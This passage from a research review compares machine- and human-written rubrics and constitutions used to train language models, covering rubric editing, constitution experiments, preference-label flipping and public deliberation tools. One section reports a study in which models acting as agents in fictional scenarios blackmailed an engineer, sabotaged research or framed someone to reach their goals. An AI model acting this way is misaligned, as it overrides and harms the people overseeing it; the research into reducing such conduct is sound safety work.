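The error measure also fails to capture the differences between the scores of attempts at the same task, which are all that count when the training method compares those attempts. Suppose the machine rubric gives two attempts 0.6 and 0.2. If the revised rubric gives them 0.5 and 0.1, the error is 0.1, but training is unaffected because the first attempt still leads by 0.4. If the revised rubric instead gives them 0.2 and 0.6, the error is 0 because the average hasn't changed, but training would now favour the second attempt. Loye and colleagues could have checked for such reversals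 by counting how often the two versions ranked the attempts differently.

Training agents on the machine rubrics gave good results. The average risk score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 52.7% to 15.9% across four safety tests. But no agent was trained on revised rubrics, so it's unclear whether the stricter criteria would have made the agents safer or just more reluctant to act.

### Rubrics as training rewards

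Gunjal and colleagues trained models on both human and machine rubrics. They used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, and scored the models against physicians' criteria.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Machine rubric, written from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

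The two best results are practically equal. Another run with machine rubrics and reference answers scored 37.2%, so a difference of one point means little. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage because the test criteria came from the same project.

Using a better model to draft the rubrics also narrowed the gap. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the prompts alone led to a score of 34.2%, 0.6 points below the score with the physicians' rubrics.

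People can also contribute by supplying their knowledge in reference answers before the model writes its draft. If a physician's answer tells the patient when to go to hospital, the model can easily turn this into a criterion, whereas someone reviewing a finished draft would have to notice that the criterion was missing. Gunjal and colleagues didn't test a model trained on machine rubrics that experts had edited, so the two approaches have not been compared.

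In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 prompts using rubrics written entirely by experts, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. The share of criteria the model met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as an untrained model some 60 times larger, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The expert rubrics clearly worked, but this was a single training run, and the researchers did not train a model on machine-written rubrics for the same prompts. The gain may come more from the detail of the criteria than from their expert authorship.

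Their method of checking criteria would also suit a machine draft. The criterion's author grades an answer by hand and checks that an LLM judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the author looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the criterion. The author then changes the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by defining alliteration as repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

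### Automatic adding and pruning in Rubricon

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates several of these improvements. Its program has a model draft five rubrics, then tests each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one. A criterion's "edge" is the share of the strong model's answers that pass minus the share of the weak model's answers that pass. If two of the strong model's five answers pass and two of the weak model's three do, the edge is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, which suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

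The program keeps the draft with the highest average edge and looks for gaps in it. It adds criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers each request in the prompt. It also has a model write bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalise. The program then gets an answer that meets every criterion, so that a second model can identify what is still missing. Finally, it deletes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

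The researchers ranked answers from eight models under the resulting rubrics and under expert rubrics, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the correlation was 0.359 for a first draft, 0.408 after one round and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. Writing bad answers and adding criteria to catch them produced the largest gain of any single step.

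Two rounds closed about 11% of the gap between the first draft and perfect agreement. The remaining gap is probably smaller than this suggests, because two experts writing separate rubrics wouldn't rank the answers identically either. On RubricBench, however, the program's rubrics picked the preferred answer only 59.8% of the time, even after the researchers excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

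In a training test on HealthBench, Rubricon's rubrics led to a score about 3 points higher than the best competing method's rubrics did. The test didn't include training on expert-written rubrics, so it doesn't show how much of the difference from expert-written criteria remained.

Like a filter based on preference labels, the edge can favour irrelevant features of the strong model's answers, such as length. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, and expect this to be much quicker than writing them from scratch.

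### Counts of expert edits

Few projects count the changes experts make to machine drafts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for use in Japan, is an exception. For each criterion, a physician could accept a model's adapted draft, choose a plain translation, write a new version or delete the criterion.

| Decision | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's adapted draft | 705 | 68.4% |
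| Draft and plain translation were identical | 140 | 13.6% |
| Chose the plain translation | 135 | 13.1% |
| Rewrote the criterion | 45 | 4.4% |
| Deleted the criterion | 5 | 0.5% |

The physicians added one criterion. They rejected the model's version in 185 cases (18%), mostly choosing the plain translation instead, which undid the model's changes. They rewrote about 8% of the criteria that the model had labelled as most heavily adapted, and less than 4% of the others.

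Two other physicians then reviewed each case and asked for corrections to 5.0% of the accepted drafts, 14.1% of the plain translations and 6.7% of the rewritten criteria. The last figure is only 3 of 45 criteria, and the first physicians had probably rewritten the most difficult ones, so it isn't evidence that rewriting made them worse.

These low editing rates probably don't apply to new machine-written rubrics. Physicians had already written the original HealthBench criteria, so reviewers had little reason to delete any or look for gaps. A high acceptance rate can also mean reviewers approved drafts too readily.

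In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote to keep or delete each machine-written criterion and suggest changes. The project keeps criteria with at least two votes in favor, then merges similar ones and applies the suggestions.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that machine-written rubrics were too uniform and sometimes missed core points. Medical experts first defined the main areas, then selected from the model's candidate criteria and gave each selection a weight from −10 to 10. Models used the results as examples to write many more rubrics, so one expert's choice could affect thousands of criteria that no expert had read.

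In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts rather than a model write the criteria, and a model flags possible faults. An expert then decides whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) plans to have physicians mark each of its author's draft criteria as keep, edit, delete or unsure, and to publish the counts. If a physician only leaves a comment, the author will reword the criterion and the physician must approve the new wording. The public projects at Anthropic and OpenAI had no such approval step.

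The author found one fault by giving the judge empty answers. In 14 of 30 cases, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and penalized it, so the author reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

### Why the gap varies

The choice of cases explains part of the conflict between RubricBench and the studies that found close agreement. If one in ten ordinary pairs were as hard as those in RubricBench, and human and machine rubrics worked equally well on the rest, the overall gap would be 2.7 points instead of 27. The hard cases still matter, because training can make them more common. If a rubric rewards answers that look complete, the model learns to write more of them, including ones with hidden errors.

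The age of the models can't be the main explanation, since GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics in both RubricBench and RUBAS. Its rubrics trailed the human ones by 28 points in RubricBench but were close to the revised ones in RUBAS. Newer models in RubricBench also didn't improve steadily. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap, at 22 points, partly because it did worse than several other models with the human rubrics. None of these comparisons tested rubrics by GPT-6 models, so the gap may be smaller now.

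The information available to the drafting model probably matters more. In RubricBench, the model received only the user's prompt. In RUBAS, GPT-5.1 was also given whether the task was harmful, the type of risk and what an evaluator should look for, and it was instructed to require a refusal in most harmful cases. RubricBench's models often failed to include that requirement. On safety prompts, judges using machine rubrics were right 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. The reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' work also gave the model information that wasn't in the prompt. Some of what looks like a lack of human judgment may therefore be a lack of context, which people could supply before drafting begins.

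The results also depend on who decides what a correct rubric is, and expert rubrics have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers didn't score highly under its physicians' rubrics. If the answers and the criteria both represent expert opinion, a machine rubric can match one but not the other.

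Some disagreements are about policy. One RubricBench prompt asks for a story with a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the machine rubric rewards vivid detail. The annotators considered the request fetishistic, and many companies would agree. But an editor at a company with looser rules for dark fiction might delete the refusal criterion, and the edited rubric would score worse on RubricBench.

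## Training experiments that change the principles or the data behind them

A better list of principles can recover more human choices without changing how a model trained on it behaves. Testing whether behavior changes requires at least two training runs that use the same prompts and settings and differ only in the principles. The 2023 comparison of the public and Standard constitutions did this, but the two lists differed in several ways. Some newer experiments isolate one kind of change, such as reducing the number of principles or adding reasons. In most of them, a program or a model made the change, and people only decided what to try.

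### Replacing the whole constitution

The largest possible edit is to replace the whole text. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* with four constitutions of ten articles each. In the consequentialist constitution, right and wrong depend on results, while the deontological one sets duties that hold regardless of results. A third follows Aristotle's virtue ethics. The fourth, called "subordinate", adapts his account of the natural slave and leaves all ultimate goals to humans.

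The researchers started from a version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything. For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote the starting model's answers to the same harmful prompts. The researchers then trained a copy of the starting model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

The starting model gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the prompts in a standard safety test. All four constitutions made it much safer, with the virtue model safest and the subordinate model least safe. But the order depended on the prompts, and the consequentialist model was safest when the safety examples were all about harassment.

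The constitutions also changed the models' stated beliefs. When asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the large model refused under every constitution, but its reasons differed. Under one it cited the harm to the team, and under another the co-worker's "inviolable dignity". Models trained on such answers also responded differently to general statements about ethics, a difference that counting refusals would not reveal. The consequentialist model agreed that it should try to maximise the happiness of as many people as possible, and the deontological model did not, even when the only safety examples both had seen were about harassment.

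So changing the whole text of a constitution can matter even when the prompts stay fixed, but it's harder to say which part of the text mattered. The virtue constitution contains instructions for "the assistant", including to give reasons for refusals, while the deontological one describes morality in general and never mentions an assistant. This difference in form could explain some of the gap in safety. Del Pinal and colleagues also list only one model for each combination of constitution and prompts, so some of the gaps may come from chance in training.

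### Cutting the number of principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested something closer to ordinary editing. They collected 495 items from sources that included Anthropic's constitution, the 2023 public project and surveys that psychologists use to measure values. They cut these to 185, mostly by source. They dropped the public project's final constitution, which researchers had reworded, and kept only the 20 participant statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the least, but they did not judge the other items one by one.

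A language model then rewrote the 185 items in a standard form, first as "The assistant should..." and then as "Choose the response that...". The researchers read all the results and corrected 11.5% of them, or about 21. For example, they changed "Choose the response that seems like a friend" to "Choose the response that makes the assistant seem like a friend". These corrections are human edits to machine-worded principles, but their effect is unknown because the researchers trained no model on the uncorrected wording.

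An algorithm made the next cut. It works roughly as follows.

1. A judge applies every principle to the same set of conversations, choosing one of two answers each time.
2. A program measures how often each pair of principles leads to the same choices, and links the principles in a network.
3. The program removes principles that duplicate others. It also rebuilds the network from 500 random resamples of the data and sorts the principles into groups each time.
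4. It keeps the principles that almost always fall into the same group and have reasonably strong links to others.

The method doesn't need human preference labels, which makes it cheap. But it also has no information about whether a principle is desirable. From the full 185 it picked 14, including two that the researchers had named "Influence Maximization" and "Risk Embrace". Most human editors would probably delete both from a constitution for a chatbot. (The researchers didn't train a model on this list.)

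For the training test, the algorithm kept 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were then trained on the same 11,230 conversations, one with all 58 principles and the other with the 15.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, or tricks to get harmful answers (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
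| Exaggerated safety, or needless caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did better on jailbreaks and about as well on everything else. Kyrychenko and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so it's safer to conclude that 15 principles were enough than that they were better. They also trained no model on 15 principles chosen at random or by a person, so any short list might have done as well. They cite a 2023 study by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants fairly harmless, though specific principles gave finer control.

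The short list's 15 principles also include four near-duplicates that most editors would have merged. All four ask for the response least likely to offend people from non-western or less industrialised backgrounds. If training drew principles at random from each list, these four determined about 7% of the labels in the long version and 27% in the short one. A judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the short list more often on all four, by 3 to 6 percentage points. With 300 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 3 points, so this is only weak evidence that the extra weight had an effect.

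Giving other principles the same weight had no effect. For example, the weight of "Humanity First", which puts the good of humanity above the assistant's own interests, rose from 1 in 58 to 1 in 15, but the judge's preference for the trained model under that principle stayed at about 24%.

### Positive and negative phrasing

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested phrasing in two ways and got opposite results. One test checked which principles matched choices people had already made. Llama-3-8B applied all 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, each with two answers and a recorded human choice. On average, it chose the same answer as people 57.8% of the time.

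Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive (what the answer should do) or negative (what it should avoid), and as describing a trait or a behaviour. The odds of matching the human choice were 27% higher for positive principles than for negative ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as being 27% more likely to match, which overstates it. If a negative principle matches 55% of choices, raising the odds by 27% gives

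$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} \times 1.27 = 1.55, \qquad \frac{1.55}{1 + 1.55} = 61\%,$$

or about six percentage points more. Principles about traits had 5% lower odds than principles about behaviours, which comes to about one point.

Even the six points may have little to do with phrasing, because the researchers compared different principles rather than two phrasings of the same one. The three that matched people's choices least often were about not building a relationship with the user, not giving medical advice and not giving financial advice. They scored about 51%, close to guessing, probably because most of the conversations had nothing to do with these subjects. Rewriting the financial principle as "choose the response that leaves financial decisions to professionals" would make it positive, but it would still be irrelevant to a question about baking.

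The other test measured which principles the trained models followed. Both trained models and the original answered 300 new prompts, and a judge chose between a trained model's answer and the original's on each of Anthropic's 58 principles. In this test, win rates were higher for the negative principles. For the model trained on all 58, eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive. That model won 62.7% of comparisons on being "least threatening or aggressive", but only 28.7% on recognising a right to universal equality and fair treatment. It won 45.5% on average across the 58 principles, so its answers fit its own constitution slightly less well than the original model's did.

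Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models handle clear, specific rules better than abstract ones. The prompts may be another reason, since they came from a dataset about harmful requests, where an answer has many chances to be less aggressive but few to affirm universal equality.

How the judge interpreted the principles also affected the win rates. Two of the 58 principles are nearly identical. Under one, the judge should choose the response that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest", and under the other, "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The trained model won 57.7% of comparisons under the first wording and 33.7% under the second. The same model answered the same prompts, so the gap must come almost entirely from the judge, which probably gave most weight to whichever quality came first. The researchers don't discuss this comparison, but it is the closest the experiment comes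 to a controlled test of rewording.

This is a problem for an editor who chooses wording by how it sounds. Most people would consider the two versions interchangeable and delete one as a duplicate, but if a judge like this one labels the training data, which one they delete could matter more than many deliberate changes of meaning. The tests of positive and negative principles had opposite results and are a weaker guide, because neither compared two phrasings of one idea. They don't justify changing every "least aggressive" to "most peaceful", or the reverse, but they do show that a principle can describe people's choices well and still have little visible effect on a model trained with it.

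### Adding reasons

Editors can also add an explanation to a principle. Anthropic gave the reasons behind its intentions in its 2026 constitution because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. The best evidence for this view comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on Anthropic's own models.

The researchers were trying to stop models from misbehaving when they work as agents. In fictional test scenarios, a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%.

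They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every transcript, but more often explained its choice in terms of ethics and values. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Since both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour, the reasoning probably made the difference, though the instruction may also have improved the answers in other ways.

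Another dataset worked as well with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude wrote the dilemmas and draft answers, then compared each answer with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Misbehaviour fell to about 1% with this rewriting step, compared with 19% without it. People wrote the instructions and chose between datasets, but they did not do the rewriting themselves.

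Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues don't give the models' sizes or say how many times they repeated each run.

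These experiments added reasons to the training answers and documents but left the wording of the constitution unchanged, so they don't directly show what happens when an editor adds "because..." to a principle. The effect probably depends on the training method. If a model rereads a section of the constitution while rewriting an answer, it can copy the reason into the answer, and the model trained on that answer will learn from it. But in the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, a reason could affect the chatbot only by changing which answer the judge model preferred.

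### Reversing an unwanted preference in the data

The closest case of curation having a measured effect on a language model comes from an edit to preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for describing in plain words what a preference dataset rewards. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features for how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model is given five examples of each feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The method drops descriptions that don't fit new pairs, then estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

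The strongest effect on Chatbot Arena was against answers that refused the user's request, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were usually right, because the user had asked for something toxic. The other answer often complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. The researchers also ran Inverse Constitutional AI for comparison, and it missed this pattern, so an editor working from its list would have found no principle against refusing that they could delete.

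The researchers then flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the preferred answer. They trained reward models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B on the original and edited data. On the safety questions of a standard test, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

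People made the important decision, that this preference was unwanted, and a program found the pairs to change. The rise is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. The error bars cover only that source of variation, and the researchers don't report how many training seeds they used. The edited reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it.

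Editing a constitution might also have a smaller effect than flipping labels, because a flipped label enters the training data directly, while a reworded principle affects training only if it changes the judge's labels. Flipping is also a stronger edit than deletion. Deleting a principle against refusals would leave the judge to its own preferences, whereas flipping the labels teaches the reward model to prefer refusals in those cases.

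A readable description isn't always a safe basis for this kind of edit. In another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Indifference to the environment was a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the participants described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An editor who assumed indifference and flipped those labels to correct for it would have rewarded answers for going off topic.

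### People correcting a model's guesses about them

In the experiments so far, researchers or models made the changes. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two studies, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, in which about two-thirds of the 899 participants edited machine-written statements about their own preferences. A language model first proposed ten qualities for each subject, such as privacy for dilemmas and humour for films. Each participant then made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, the editors saw three statements about what the choice suggested they liked or disliked. One group of editors could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

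The researchers then fitted a small model for each person, with one weight for each quality. In slightly simplified notation, they chose the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\log L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2.$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the probability of the person's actual choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and the middle term keeps the weights small. The last term pulls the weights towards $\bar{\theta}$, the average of the person's edited statements, in which a removed statement counts as zero. If someone sees four equally strong statements that they like humour, removing two halves the target for humour. Setting $\mu$ to zero ignores the edits, so the researchers could compare predictions with and without them for the same person and choices. The formula has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on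 a training seed.

The table gives the change in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting.

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. Neither type of edit was better in both studies. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. This is direct evidence that people can improve a model by editing machine-written text, but these people were experts on the subject, their own taste. Someone editing a constitution has to judge what is good for millions of users, and testing the model on held-out choices can't settle whether they got it right.

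The participants also compared a profile of their preferences based on the edits with one based on their choices alone. They preferred the edited profile in every case, including the film study's keep-or-remove group, where the edits hadn't improved accuracy at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this group's preference for the edited profile was more than twice as strong as that of the corresponding group in the dilemma study, where the edits had helped. (The profiles used settings fixed before the study, while the accuracy figures come from settings tuned afterwards, so the two results don't describe exactly the same models.)

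## Surveys and votes on machine-drafted principles

As the film study showed, people can approve of edits that don't improve accuracy, so researchers have to measure approval separately. Several projects have asked people to judge machine-drafted text directly.

Bell and colleagues did this for whole constitutions. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, extends Inverse Constitutional AI by giving the model not only people's choices between answers but also the reasons they wrote down (as in the "flurk" example) and survey responses from PRISM. In those responses, people described in their own words the principles that an AI should follow whatever it is doing.

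The model rewrites each reason or survey response as one or more short principles. A program groups similar principles, and a model summarises the most central ones in each group. The program scores summaries drawn from reasons by how well they predict the annotators' choices. Survey responses have no choices attached, so for those the program favours groups whose members are close in meaning, as a rough sign of consensus. The top five summaries of each kind form a list of ten, with no human editing.

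For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran the original method on the same preference data, but without the reasons or the survey. This produced ten principles, nearly all about presentation, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The new list also has some principles about presentation, but it includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and a principle about acting impartially.

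### Whole lists and single principles

Bell and colleagues showed both lists to 51 Americans and asked which they preferred.

| Question | New list | Original method's list | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| For my own use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI used by the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

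Another 50 people saw six principles one at a time, three from each list, and rated them on five-point scales. This time the original method's principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, though most of the gaps were within the margin of error. They averaged 4.57 for personal agreement, against 4.44 for the new list's principles, and 3.96 for moral grounding, against 3.90. The largest gap was for fairness, at 4.33 against 4.08.

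The likely reason is that hardly anyone objects to a sensible principle. People agree that an AI should answer the question and that it should avoid harmful information, so the ratings bunch near the top of the scale. The main fault of the original method's list is that none of its ten principles mentions accuracy, harm or fairness, but someone who sees only "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" can't know that.

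This is a problem for any workflow in which people approve principles one at a time. If an editor pooled the 20 principles and kept the ten with the highest average ratings, seven would come from the original method's list and three from the new one. The editor would drop the principle about false or harmful information, which ranked 16th, and the one about impartiality, which ranked 18th. Yet people who compared whole lists often gave accuracy, safety, ethics or fairness as their reason for preferring the new list. (Bell and colleagues say that all 70 comments mentioning safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, but their table of themes has at most 48 such mentions.) Each principle had only about 15 ratings, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the editor could not have learned from the ratings that these qualities mattered to people comparing whole lists.

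Participants in the 2023 public project also voted on one statement at a time, and the physicians who edited JHealthBench-L decided on one criterion at a time. A final review of the whole list would be cheap. Bell and colleagues paid each participant $2.50, so their comparison of whole lists cost about $130.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. They may be right, but the two surveys also differed in format. People compared the lists side by side, which makes small differences easy to see, whereas they rated each principle alone on a scale that left little room for higher ratings. They might also have preferred the principle about harm to the one about detail if they had seen them side by side. Asking people to rate one whole list without seeing the other would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of seeing the principles together.

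The two lists also drew on different data, so the new list's success doesn't show that annotators' reasons made the difference. Words related to fairness appear in 0.7% of the annotators' reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM survey responses, and words related to safety appear in 2.5% and 10.7%. Most of the new list's appeal could therefore come from the survey, and Bell and colleagues didn't test a list based on reasons alone.

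### Models trained on the two lists

Bell and colleagues then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one on each list, using a version of Constitutional AI. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on the new list scored 62.4% and the other scored 62.1%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, their accuracy was 42.3% and 42.7% respectively, and their bias scores were nearly the same.

The researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and labelled the themes in each answer. The models' answers differed much more on these prompts.

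| Theme | New list | Original method's list |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Offers harmless resources or advice | 66% | 39% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 42% | 16% |
| Makes harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Contains misinformation | 0% | 7% |

The gap in harmful suggestions is more than four times its standard error, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The training process also offers a plausible explanation. The training prompts came from the same hostile collection, and a judge model compared pairs of answers using one randomly drawn principle. If the principle favors detail and the prompt requests something harmful, the judge may well pick the answer that complies more fully. The original method's list has several principles that favor detail and none about harm to offset them.

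The size of the gap is less certain. Only one model was trained on each list, and the researchers labelled the answers themselves. Two of them labelled a sample of 32 and settled their differences, but a single researcher labelled each of the rest. Bell and colleagues don't say whether the labellers knew which model had written each answer. Some of the labels are also debatable. Asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the model trained on the original method's list wrote a muddled piece that called a rumour about a waterproof phone false. The researchers labelled this as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. The two models gave identical answers in another published example, a request for a false story to ruin an actress's reputation.

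### Letting participants correct the draft

The people in Bell and colleagues' surveys could only judge the lists, but other projects have let participants change what a model drafted for them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) call their method moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do.

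A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what matters in answering. If someone began with a slogan, it asked about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It used the conversation to draft a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion was whether the answer encourages the person to make her own choice without imposing another agenda. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

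Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two discussions on Polis, the platform used in the 2023 public project, and their method scored higher on every relevant survey question. These results are good evidence that people accept a machine's draft of their values when they can correct it. They are weaker evidence that the method produces better principles, because people naturally feel represented by a card about their own views, whereas Polis users mostly vote on other people's statements. The reported figures also don't separate participants who changed their cards from those who accepted the first draft.

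*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts text for a small group rather than one person. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on how people reach agreement through discussion. The drafts covered questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

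1. Up to five people privately write down their opinions.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a program uses the predictions to hold a simulated election. The system repeats this to get several winning statements.
4. The participants rank those statements and write criticisms of the top one.
5. The model drafts revised statements using the criticisms, and the participants rank these too.

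Participants chose the best revised statement over the best original one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so merely because the revision came later and they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms, then showed them some statements from a model that had seen the criticisms and some from a model that hadn't. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

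This is one of the few controlled tests of whether human feedback improves a machine-drafted text, as judged by the people who gave the feedback. The participants only commented and the model did the rewriting, so an editor who changes a constitution directly might do better or worse. The texts were also statements on issues such as the voting age rather than instructions for a chatbot.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine's drafts with human ones. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote group statements, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Their statements were about 20 words shorter on average, but the machine's still won more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements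 clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. These results give some support to having a model write the draft and people criticise it.

### The model's influence on what people approve

People who correct a draft have more control than people who only vote on it, but the model still determines much of what they see. In the second part of moral graph elicitation, GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards in which one value might be a wiser version of the other. It then wrote a story about somebody who moved from one value to the other, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the final graph linked the two values.

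The prompts for these stories were designed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" could be a response to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction. If those participants also thought the character had become wiser, the votes would reveal little about the values.

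The ranking also depends on which pairs GPT-4 chose. The final graph had 100 links among 85 values, which can form 3,570 pairs. The values were ranked with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, so being judged wiser than a highly ranked value helps a value more than being judged wiser than an obscure one. A value that GPT-4 never paired with a better-known one therefore had little chance of ranking highly. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had considered or had an abortion, rose in the ranking as the researchers added votes, but fell slightly under a simple vote count. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is a single example.

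According to the paper's abstract, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. But each participant saw only their own value and two neighbouring ones, and said whether their own was in a fair position. The result shows that most participants accepted where their own value was placed, not that they had reviewed and approved all 85 values.

In the Habermas Machine, the model's influence comes mostly from the simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, this election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Because of the election, participants ranked only drafts that a model had predicted their group would like. If the prediction was wrong, the draft they would have liked best might never have reached them. The conveners of the 2023 public project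 had similar control over the list of candidates, but there people rather than a model decided which statements to remove.

Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, raise broader objections. They reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to find ways to involve the public in decisions about AI, including moral graph elicitation, and interviewed members of about half the teams. They begin with an exchange about abortion between a participant and a chatbot. The participant wrote that the girl in question needed support from someone who wouldn't push her, and information about available medical help. The chatbot summarised this as valuing decisions that reflect people's own needs and values. The summary is reasonable, but it leaves out the medical information, which might be the most useful part for a chatbot to act on. A participant would have to notice the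 omission to correct it.

Moats and Ganguly also question whether one procedure can suit everyone. In another of the ten projects, satisfaction with the process differed between people who trusted AI and people who didn't. Someone who distrusts chatbots may not want to explain their values to one, so a high approval rate among those who finish an interview could leave out the people with the strongest objections. Moats and Ganguly interpreted project reports and interviews, and did not test how often this happens.

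### One statement for everyone, or several

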